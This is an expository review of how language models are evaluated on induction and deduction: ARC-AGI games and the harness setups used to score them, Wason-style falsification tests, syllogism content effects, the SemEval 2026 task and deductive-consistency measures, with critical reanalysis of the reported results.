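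In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but often requires applying several rules in a row. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 for the first version. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

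Smaller systems have caught up as well. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The test is now nearly saturated.

It is less clear how much of this progress comes from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation keeps its scoring puzzles private, so models can't recall the answers. But a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and then train on the correct reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether on purpose or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and didn't say which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches the ARC colour code.

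That is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the material raised its score. A model with a lot of practice still has to find the rule of each new puzzle, but it is much better at choosing which rules to try first.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed examples with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo action and a click on a cell. It isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to choose its own evidence by trying actions and seeing what changes. It can discover that its idea of the rules is wrong when a move has an unexpected effect.

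Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested the games with players that acted at random, to make sure that a level could rarely be completed by luck alone.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)²

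Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is roughly the median number for people who finished the level. A model that takes 100 actions when h is 10 gets 1% for the level, and one that takes twice h gets 25%. A model can earn a small bonus on a level by taking fewer than h actions, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the last one counts for a third of the score.

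A low score can therefore mean that a model failed or that it was slow. But finishing the first of five levels at human speed earns 6.7% of a game's score, so a model averaging below 1% rarely did that. The human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

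The best scores on the foundation's semi-private games, which it uses to test commercial models, rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures come from the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels.

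### What the two setups measure

The software around a model, often called a harness, passes it the current state of the game and sends the model's action back to the game. It also determines what the model keeps from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model keeps any notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long conversation.

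OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), summarises the complaint. The setup showed GPT-5.6 Sol its past actions and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind those actions, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

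The standard setup thus measures both how well a model finds the rules and how well it writes notes to continue from after forgetting everything else. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted setup is closer to the conditions under which the foundation tested people. GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while in the adapted setup it was over 98% at both levels. Much of the extra effort in the standard setup therefore probably went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out.

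The model clearly mattered a great deal to Astra's score, despite the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already given Sol retained reasoning and condensed history in July, yet Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. These settings also contain no hints about the games.

Some other harnesses contain strategies for this kind of game. The foundation reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97% on a version of one game when using a harness from Duke University and 0% without it, but scored 0% on another game either way. Scores obtained with such a harness may reflect the work of the people who built it more than the model's ability.

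The adapted setup makes models harder to compare because each provider can have different settings. Chollet told The Decoder, a news site, that this was "a potential parity issue", but an acceptable one if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The same article ranks OpenAI's 38.3% above the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison was probably also unfair because the two scores seem to come from different sets of games. Sol's 13.3% was a score on the public games, so the 38.3% must be too. Opus 5's score was probably on the semi-private games, since it is described as four times the previous record, which fits Sol's 7.8% on those games.

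Using the same setup for every model doesn't make the comparison neutral either, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026), ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. It makes sense to report both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores and the setup used for each. The 100% is a better measure of whether it can find the rules of these games, while the 70.3% better shows how it does with only its own notes.

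Several successful systems write the rules down and test them. Zeng and colleagues have a model write a game's mechanism as a program, compare the program's predictions with what has happened so far, and use the program to plan moves. This resembles SolverLearner, except that the model also gathers the evidence and corrects the program. They report 99% on the public games, but they used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. The foundation also cautions against public-game scores in general, because replaying recorded human moves gets 100% on those games.

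*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open model. Its agents test hypotheses with short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The entry scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar without a harness that told it to. ARC Prize found that it described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called this a genuine advance by multiple accounts and said the key question is how robust the ability is.

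### Wason's task and negative tests

An experiment from 1960 shows more directly than a game score whether a model tests its ideas well. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. They could propose other triples, and Wason told them whether each one fitted. Many people suspected something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. These fitted, so they became more confident and announced the wrong rule. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. A triple like 1, 2, 3 would have shown them their mistake, because it breaks their rule but still fits Wason's.

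Psychologists called this confirmation bias and at first considered it irrational. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha gave a more careful account in 1987. A positive test is an example that fits the solver's hypothesis, and a negative test is one that doesn't. Which of them can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule:

- If the hypothesis is too narrow, as in Wason's task, every positive test gets a yes. Only a negative test can reveal the mistake, and it does so when the answer is an unexpected yes.
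- If the hypothesis is too broad, only a positive test can reveal it. Suppose the rule is "even numbers below 20" and the solver believes "even numbers". Trying 30, 32, 34 gets a no, and the solver learns something.
- If the hypothesis and the rule overlap only partly, or not at all, either kind of test can work.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) turned the task into a benchmark. It uses words instead of numbers because models have probably read about 2, 4, 6. The player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" when the hidden rule is "animals". All three are vertebrates, so the player may form a hypothesis that is too narrow. A player who believes the rule is "vertebrates" would learn nothing by proposing a salmon, a frog and an eagle, since the answer would be yes under either rule. If the player instead proposed an ant, a crab and a worm, the unexpected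 yes would refute the hypothesis.

There are 100 games of up to 20 turns. The player has to state its current hypothesis with every test, so the researchers could follow how its ideas changed. Series items and grid puzzles don't allow this. The player can go on testing after a wrong final guess.

The researchers tested 12 models. The best two, GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B, are both OpenAI reasoning models and found the rule in 75% and 68% of the games. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning, found it in 41%. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, did worse than every model without extended reasoning, at 21% and 12%.

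Models that made more negative tests did better. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, but between 66% and 82% of the tests by models without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, the share of positive tests had a rank correlation of −0.78 with success. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between the language models. The estimated odds of success with only positive tests were about a sixtieth of the odds with only negative tests.

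These results don't show that models should make negative tests in every setting. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games so that first hypotheses would usually be too narrow, and a model that always tests outside its hypothesis would do well for that reason alone. To check whether the hypotheses were too narrow, they had GPT-5-Mini compare each one with the true rule. For almost all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the turns, so negative tests were usually the right choice. A fairer test of judgment would also include games where the first hypothesis is too broad and measure whether the model changes its strategy.

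Refuting a hypothesis is also only useful if the next one is better. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its current hypothesis with 59% of its tests and GPT-5.2-Chat with 50%, yet GPT-5.2-Chat won more games. In the games they lost, models often proposed hypotheses about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat did this at least once in 92% of its lost games. Perhaps it did so because it had no more hypotheses about meaning to propose, in which case the spelling hypotheses would be more a symptom of failure than a cause.

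The same language model played both sides, in separate conversations, and so judged its own proposals, which is a possible flaw. Its judgments still seem to have been good enough, since they agreed with a human annotator's in roughly 85% to 95% of cases for most models, and the errors made no clear difference to who won.

### When written reasoning made induction worse

The good results of reasoning models on these tests contradict an earlier finding. In May 2025, Jin, Luo and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that reasoning models were worse than ordinary ones at finding hidden rules.

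The games were modified versions of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack. Each combined normal rules with special ones that the researchers had invented. For example, a chess piece might move any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and a dice roll might beat everything if its sum was prime. The models read records of play and had to state the rules. They couldn't make moves of their own, so the games tested whether they could explain the evidence they were given, but not whether they could choose what evidence to collect.

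The study compared four ordinary models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) with four reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini). Most got over 90% of the normal rules right, but their results differed on the special rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

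To find out why, the researchers read the written reasoning of three of the models and sorted the errors into three kinds:

- In a breakdown error, the model asks itself the wrong question, for example about an irrelevant feature of the cards.
- In a solving error, it asks a sensible question and answers it wrongly.
- In a summary error, it stops too early or goes on too long before settling on an answer.

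Solving errors made up about 80% or more of the failures in nearly every game. The most common type was unnecessary arithmetic, such as treating card suits as numbers. It accounted for 47% of DeepSeek-R1's errors in chess and 60% in the dice game. Other solving errors were generalising from too few examples and inventing rules that the record did not support.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat the model's current belief as a point at some distance from the truth, and each step of reasoning changes the error e as follows:

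e(k) = (1 − γα) e(k−1) − γε

Here α measures how well the model's question to itself addresses its current error, from −1 to 1, γ is how much the model lets the answer change its belief, and ε is random error in the answer. A good question reduces the existing error, a misleading one (negative α) increases it, and every step adds some noise. From this they derive an ideal length of reasoning, after which more steps do harm.

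Under this formula, though, the expected squared error can fall and then rise only if later steps are worse than earlier ones in some respect. If γ and the typical quality of the questions and answers stay the same, the expected squared error after each step is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed amount, so it either keeps falling or keeps rising. Later steps may well be worse in real models, but that is an additional assumption.

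A more practical weakness is that the experiment often compared small reasoning models with large ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ in versions with 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Grok-3-Mini, as its name suggests, was also small. o3 is the only reasoning model to which this objection clearly doesn't apply. Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one, although it was itself being tested.

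However, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones in most of the games when the researchers combined a template for breaking down the problem, worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

Results from 2026 suggest that the strongest models no longer have this problem in general. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, the large reasoning models were clearly ahead and only the smallest fell behind, as we would expect if size explains part of the 2025 finding. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose with reasoning effort in the standard setup, and so did GPT-5.4's on scrambled alphabets. But these tests differ from the four games, so we can't infer from them whether a current model would still do arithmetic on the suits of playing cards.

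## Syllogisms and longer proofs as tests of deduction

The answer key of an induction test depends partly on someone's judgment of which rule is simplest. Deduction tests avoid this problem because a conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't. Psychologists have studied how people solve syllogisms since the early 20th century. Syllogisms have so few forms that a person can check them all.

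### The forms of a syllogism

Each sentence in a syllogism relates two classes in one of four ways:

- All A are B.
- No A are B.
- Some A are B.
- Some A are not B.

"Some" means at least one and possibly all. This differs from everyday speech, where "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed.

The two premises share one class, B, and the solver has to work out what they imply about the other two, A and C. The classes can come in four arrangements:

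| Arrangement | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | B–C |
| 2 | B–A | C–B |
| 3 | A–B | C–B |
| 4 | B–A | B–C |

Each premise has four possible forms and the terms have four possible arrangements, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 premise pairs. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 27 of them imply some conclusion about A and C. For the other 37, the right answer is "nothing follows".

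The figure of 27 assumes that every class has at least one member, which logicians call existential import. Aristotle's logic makes this assumption, but modern logic doesn't, so it counts "all unicorns are white" as true because there are no unicorns. Without the assumption, five of the 27 pairs have no valid conclusion, which leaves 22. One of the five is "all B are A" and "all B are C", which implies "some A are C" only if there is at least one B.

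Another common figure is 24 valid forms out of 256, which Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) give in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. It counts complete arguments instead of premise pairs, with the order of the classes in the conclusion fixed.

The premises "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" imply that some chemists are not artists, assuming there are any bakers. We can show this by drawing one circle for the artists, a separate one for the bakers, and a larger one for the chemists around the bakers. Everyone in the bakers' circle is then a chemist but not an artist.

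The premises allow the chemists' circle to overlap the artists' circle, so the more tempting conclusion, "no artists are chemists", doesn't follow. Suppose a town has two inhabitants. Ann is an artist and a chemist, and Bob is a baker and a chemist. Both premises are true in this town, but one artist is a chemist. One such counterexample is enough to show that a conclusion doesn't follow. In the data that Eisape and colleagues used, people gave the correct conclusion only 3% of the time, and the great majority chose the tempting one.

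*Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) describes two errors that explain many wrong answers. In the atmosphere effect, solvers pick a conclusion that resembles the premises, such as a "no" conclusion after a "no" premise. In a conversion error, they take "all A are B" to also mean "all B are A".

### Crossing validity with belief

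People also tend to accept a conclusion because they believe it. To measure this, psychologists cross validity with believability, so that each argument falls into one of four groups. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
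| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form. The one about mice is a counterexample to the one about roses, because its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

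Logic and belief agree about the robins and the mice, and conflict about the whales and the roses. The content effect is the accuracy on items where they agree minus the accuracy on items where they conflict. Suppose a model gets these scores, with equally many items in each group:

| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 96% | 80% |
| Invalid | 64% | 92% |

Its accuracy is (96 + 92) / 2 = 94% where logic and belief agree and (80 + 64) / 2 = 72% where they conflict. The content effect is the difference, 22 percentage points. A solver who judged arguments only by whether the conclusion was believable would have an effect of 100 points. One who called every argument valid would have an effect of zero, so the content effect means little without the accuracy.

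### Syllogism results from 2023 and 2024

Eisape and colleagues compared four sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google models, with 139 people who had answered all 64 syllogisms online. Each syllogism had nine answer options: the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". The syllogisms were about unrelated classes, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so beliefs about the world didn't help.

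On the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. On the other 37, the models hardly ever chose "nothing follows", so their accuracy was close to zero. Over all 64 pairs, the best model would have scored about 32%. In a review of six earlier studies, people got 45% of the pairs with a valid conclusion and 41% of the others right, or about 43% overall. The larger models were thus more logical than people only on the 27 pairs. The prompt was partly responsible for how rarely the models chose "nothing follows", since Eisape and colleagues also describe a different procedure that does get this answer from them.

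The models also showed some human biases. When the premises run from A to B and from B to C, people prefer conclusions that begin with A, even if one that begins with C is just as valid. All four models showed the same bias, somewhat more strongly than people did.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) tested whether prompting or further training could remove these weaknesses in open models from the Pythia and LLaMA families. On pairs of premises from which nothing follows, the best result was 32.5%, by LLaMA-3 70B. They suggest that the smaller LLaMA-3 8B relied on the atmosphere of the premises. This would explain why models tend not to answer "nothing follows", since any two premises contain words like "all" or "some" that suggest a conclusion.

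Showing the models five solved examples raised accuracy on the valid pairs, but the content effect remained and the models contradicted themselves more often. The examples didn't help on pairs where the correct answer was "nothing follows", even when all five had the same form as the question and therefore the same answer.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained the models on syllogisms with invented words as nouns, so that the statements were neither believable nor unbelievable. Afterwards, LLaMA-3 8B was almost perfect on both valid and invalid pairs and no longer showed a content effect. However, the training examples covered all 64 forms, so only the nouns in the test were new. The model may have learned something like a table of 64 answers. When the researchers lengthened the arguments to three and four premises, the trained model's accuracy fell more than the prompted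 model's but remained higher.

### Results of newer models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They started from 40 arguments, then added versions with nonsense words and versions with the premises in reverse order. Six models scored above 95%. The results for some of the 14 were:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of valid arguments accepted | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
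| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | +0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.0% | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 46.7% | +31.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | −13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16.2% | +46.9 |

The small effects at the top are reliable, because a model that makes almost no errors can't have a large bias. The large effects at the bottom are harder to interpret because the four groups of items differ greatly in size. The paper's totals imply 18 valid believable items, 58 valid unbelievable ones, 20 invalid believable ones and 64 invalid unbelievable ones. Most items where logic and belief agree are therefore invalid, and most items where they conflict are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would get 64 of the 82 agreeing items right and 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, which gives a content effect of 52 points even if content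 had no influence on its answers.

Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Its measured effect would still have been about 43 points if it had treated believable and unbelievable conclusions exactly alike. Gemma 3 27B leaned the other way, accepting about 54% of the invalid arguments and 93% of the valid ones. With these groups, that tendency alone would make its effect negative. The 80 nonsense items also count as unbelievable, although nobody has beliefs about "blargs" and "zimons". The study's average effect of 10.8 points is therefore weak evidence about belief.

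Poddar and colleagues also scored each answer by whether it matched the believability of the conclusion, and called this measure natural language understanding. The best models scored about 52%, and the researchers concluded that these models excel at formal logic but struggle to judge plausibility. The score doesn't show that they struggle with plausibility, because the prompt asked only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Validity and believability agree on 82 of the 160 items, so a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51%. Testing judgments of plausibility would require a second question, such as whether the conclusion is true.

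A 2026 competition at SemEval, a yearly workshop on evaluating language systems, was devoted to separating content from form. In one of its training items, not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, and therefore every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. The organisers ranked systems by a score that combines accuracy with the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

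The content effect here is an average of the absolute differences in accuracy between the groups. Muhamad and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, when asked directly, got 98.4% of the English items right and had a content effect of 2.1. Its score was 45.7, less than half of a perfect score.

The penalty seems excessive. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large the effect would look for a solver with no bias at all. If its accuracy is a in every group, and each group has N items, the expected effect is about

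200 √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

The English test had 191 items, or about 48 per group, so the formula gives 2.3 for an accuracy of 98%. Chance differences don't cancel out because every difference counts as positive, so Gemini's 2.1 is no evidence of a bias. Only four submissions to the English task had an effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

Muhamad and colleagues scored 100% by having Gemini rewrite each argument in standard form, then having an ordinary program look up that form in a list of valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* and also got a perfect score. Because the program does the deduction, these scores provide little evidence about whether a language model can deduce.

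Kartáč and colleagues tried a similar division of labour with Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model. On 500 practice items, it scored 84% with a content effect of 15 when it judged the arguments directly. When it only translated them into logical formulas for a theorem prover, accuracy rose to 96% and the effect fell to 2. When it judged the translated formulas without the prover, it scored only 79%. So this small model's main weakness was deduction rather than understanding the sentences. As in the 2024 study, training could help small models. After Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced real things with abstract placeholders in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 96% with a content effect of 2.

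Many of the errors that high-scoring systems still make come from flawed test items. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 practice items their system got wrong and found that ten had an incorrect answer key. Others were ambiguously worded. For example, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that no flowers are plants or only that some are not. The organisers corrected the faulty keys for the final test, but the best models score close to the maximum on short English syllogisms.

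### Whether a content effect is a mistake

The conclusion that whales walk follows from the premises, but it is false, as is the premise that all mammals walk. The test item is only about whether the conclusion follows, so rejecting the argument is the wrong answer. Someone who rejects it still has a good reason, because outside a test an absurd conclusion is useful evidence against an argument and is often quicker to notice than a flaw in the logic.

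Accepting the argument about roses can also be defended. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) argue that it may be unfair to criticise models for such biases, because everyday reasoning includes abduction as well as deduction. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who derived abduction from the syllogism by swapping a premise with the conclusion. For example, if everything in the bag is white and these balls were in the bag, then they are white. Swapping the second premise with the conclusion gives an abduction, in which everything in the bag is white and these balls are white, so perhaps they were in the bag. This is an error as a deduction but may be a sensible guess about where the balls came from. Models learn from ordinary text, which presumably contains plenty of such guesses.

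If this defence is right, models should be good at abduction. Abe and colleagues wrote 216 abductive problems and 216 matching deductive ones. In the abductive problems, the model saw a rule and an observation and chose between a hypothesis, its negation and "neither is a good explanation". The accuracy of the two strongest models was:

| Model | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 42% | 72% |
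| GPT-4, eight examples | 29% | 96% |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 37% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B, eight examples | 75% | 85% |

The researchers had expected abduction to be easier. They also found that GPT-4 did worse in both abduction and deduction when the rule contradicted common sense. So the models do not appear to have had a skill at abduction that tests of deduction missed.

However, the answer key weakens this result. In one problem, everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy, and some cakes are made there. The model has to decide whether "these cakes are spicy" is a good explanation. The correct answer in the key is no, because the hypothesis doesn't explain why the cakes were made there, even though it follows from the rule and the observation. The same is true of all the problems where the answer is "neither", which make up half the set. Without examples, GPT-4 got none of these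 right, but it got 80% or more of the others right. It may have chosen certain conclusions over good explanations, which would be little evidence of poor logic.

People's results depend on the material as well. On the 80 multiple-choice problems of Ozeki and colleagues, people got 60% right when the problem contained a statement contrary to common belief, such as "all animals are tomatoes", and 51% when it didn't. Perhaps an absurd premise makes it obvious that world knowledge is irrelevant, though the absurd problems may also have had easier forms. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern in English, getting 25% right on the problems that conflicted with belief and 73% on the rest. In Japanese the gap was only five points.

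Whether a content effect is an error seems to depend mostly on the instructions. Knowledge of whales is relevant when a model is asked only "is this a good argument?", but letting it decide the answer is an understandable failure of deduction when the model is told to assume the premises and judge what follows. This matters in practice because someone who asks what a contract implies needs to know the implication even if it is surprising. Given clear instructions, the strongest models now seem able to keep prior knowledge from affecting their answers, at least for arguments with two premises.

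### What longer proofs add

A table with 64 rows is enough to solve every standard syllogism. No table can cover all longer proofs because there is no limit to their number. Test designers make these proofs harder in several ways.

Evaluators can increase a problem's proof depth, the number of steps between the premises and the conclusion. If every poodle is a dog, every dog is a mammal, every mammal is an animal and Rex is a poodle, it takes three steps to show that Rex is an animal. According to Jiang and Zhai's *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), generated tests such as ProofWriter and PrOntoQA let evaluators control the structure or depth of a problem.

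Another method is to add irrelevant premises, so that the solver has to find the ones that matter. In the SemEval competition, this lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 98% to 96% in English and from 97% to 87% across twelve languages. The researchers found that related but useless sentences often distracted the model.

Conditionals, sentences of the form "if p, then q", lead to their own kinds of error. Suppose a match is always off when it rains. If the match is on, it isn't raining, but if the match is off, it may still be dry. Wason, who devised the number task, also devised a test of conditionals. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver has to turn over A and 7 to check the rule, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks it. Most people don't turn over the 7, but many do better when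 the rule is about something familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. Abe and colleagues cite an earlier study that found language models were also more accurate on this task when the content was realistic.

Logic-grid puzzles combine many constraints. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal live in houses 1, 2 and 3, in some order, and each has a different pet, either a cat, a dog or a fish. Ben lives in house 1, the dog lives directly to the right of Ann, and Ann doesn't have the cat. Ann can't live in house 3, because nobody lives to the right of it, so she lives in house 2 and Cal lives in house 3 with the dog. Ann must then have the fish, and Ben must have the cat.

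A puzzle with n houses and m kinds of fact about each has (n!)^m possible arrangements, which comes to 36 for this puzzle and about 25 billion for the classic version with five houses and five kinds of fact. Evaluators can therefore make the puzzles as hard as they like. Jiang and Zhai cite ZebraLogic, a benchmark of such puzzles, as evidence that reasoning models' performance can collapse as complexity grows.

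### Deductive consistency

A wrong final answer to a long problem doesn't reveal whether the solver misunderstood the premises or lost its way later. Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DeduCE*, developed a measure called deductive consistency to tell these apart. They applied it to GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. A problem of this type might say that Mia buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 10 pencils and divides the rest between 2 friends. The values along the way are 48, 38 and 19. The method works like this:

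1. A language model turns a known solution into a template and a short Python program, and automatic checks remove problems where the two disagree.
2. The evaluators change the numbers, for example from 4 boxes to 5, and run the program to get the new values, here 60, 50 and 25.
3. They give the tested model the new problem together with the first k correct steps. With k = 1, the model is told that there are 60 pencils.
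4. They check whether the value l steps further on is right. For l = 1 that value is 50, and for l = 2 it is 25.

Deductive consistency for a given k and l is the share of problems in which the model gets that value right. A drop as k grows means the model has trouble with more premises, and a drop as l grows means it has trouble with longer chains of inference.

Pandey and colleagues tested six models from the Phi, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on 165 problems. Giving the models more steps, up to a maximum of seven, made little difference, but consistency fell by 15% to 30% as the chain grew from one step to five. On the original problems, however, every model was perfectly consistent at every length, which the researchers took as a sign of memorisation.

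The comparison with the original problems is weaker than it looks because the researchers kept only problems whose original version all the models had answered correctly, which made near-perfect scores on those versions almost certain. Accuracy does decline with length, but the later steps of a chain aren't necessarily harder for models. A solver that got 4% to 9% of steps wrong, regardless of their position in the chain, would show about the same decline between the first step and the fifth.

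Most of the mistakes were in arithmetic rather than logic, so the method partly measures calculation. Some of the altered problems were absurd, such as one with 97 days in a week, and models sometimes contradicted the facts they were given. This resembles the content effect in syllogisms. The tested models are old, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its scores.

### Competence-based evaluation

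Jiang and Zhai question whether accuracy on a fixed set of problems is the right thing to measure. They cite an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 scored higher on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logical reading questions, when prompted to avoid logical reasoning. They propose instead to pick one rule, generate problems of any size that require it, and check whether a model applies it correctly however the problem is worded.

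The rule in their main experiment is that if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Cy, then Amy is in front of Cy. A program puts n people in a random line, with n doubling from 4 to 1,024. It lists in random order the n − 1 comparisons between neighbours, then adds the question of whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. It also makes a second version of the problem by reversing some sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", which leaves the correct answer unchanged.

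Let R be the share of pairs where the model gets both versions right, D the share where it gets both wrong, and U the share where it gets exactly one right. Then R + D + U = 1, and the average accuracy is R + U/2. A model meets the competence condition only if it gets both versions right throughout the whole family of problems. A single failure shows that it doesn't, but no finite number of successes can prove that it does.

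With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73%. It got both versions right in 57% of pairs, both wrong in about 10% and only one right in 33%. In a third of the cases, then, its answer depended on the wording. Over all sizes, the results for four of the models were:

| Model | Original version right | Reworded version right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
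| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (minimal reasoning) | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (no reasoning) | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% |

Rewording made GPT-5-mini fail some problems it had solved and solve about as many that it had failed, so its accuracy was almost the same on both versions. Comparing pairs reveals these changes. Vocabulary also mattered. When the people stood to the left and right of each other instead of in front and behind, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93% to 71%, mainly because it answered "yes" far too often.

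These models answered with little or no written reasoning, which made a large difference. GPT-5.4 got 77% of the original problems right without reasoning, 98% with low effort and 99.9% with high effort. At high effort it also got 99.4% of the reworded problems right. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94% on the original version at high effort but only 65% on the reworded one. The wording in that test also changed in other ways, so length alone may not explain the drop.

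The competence condition is so strict that any solver with even a small error rate will eventually fail it. People would surely fail well before reading a thousand sentences about a queue. How accuracy changes with a problem's size and wording is more informative than whether a model passes.

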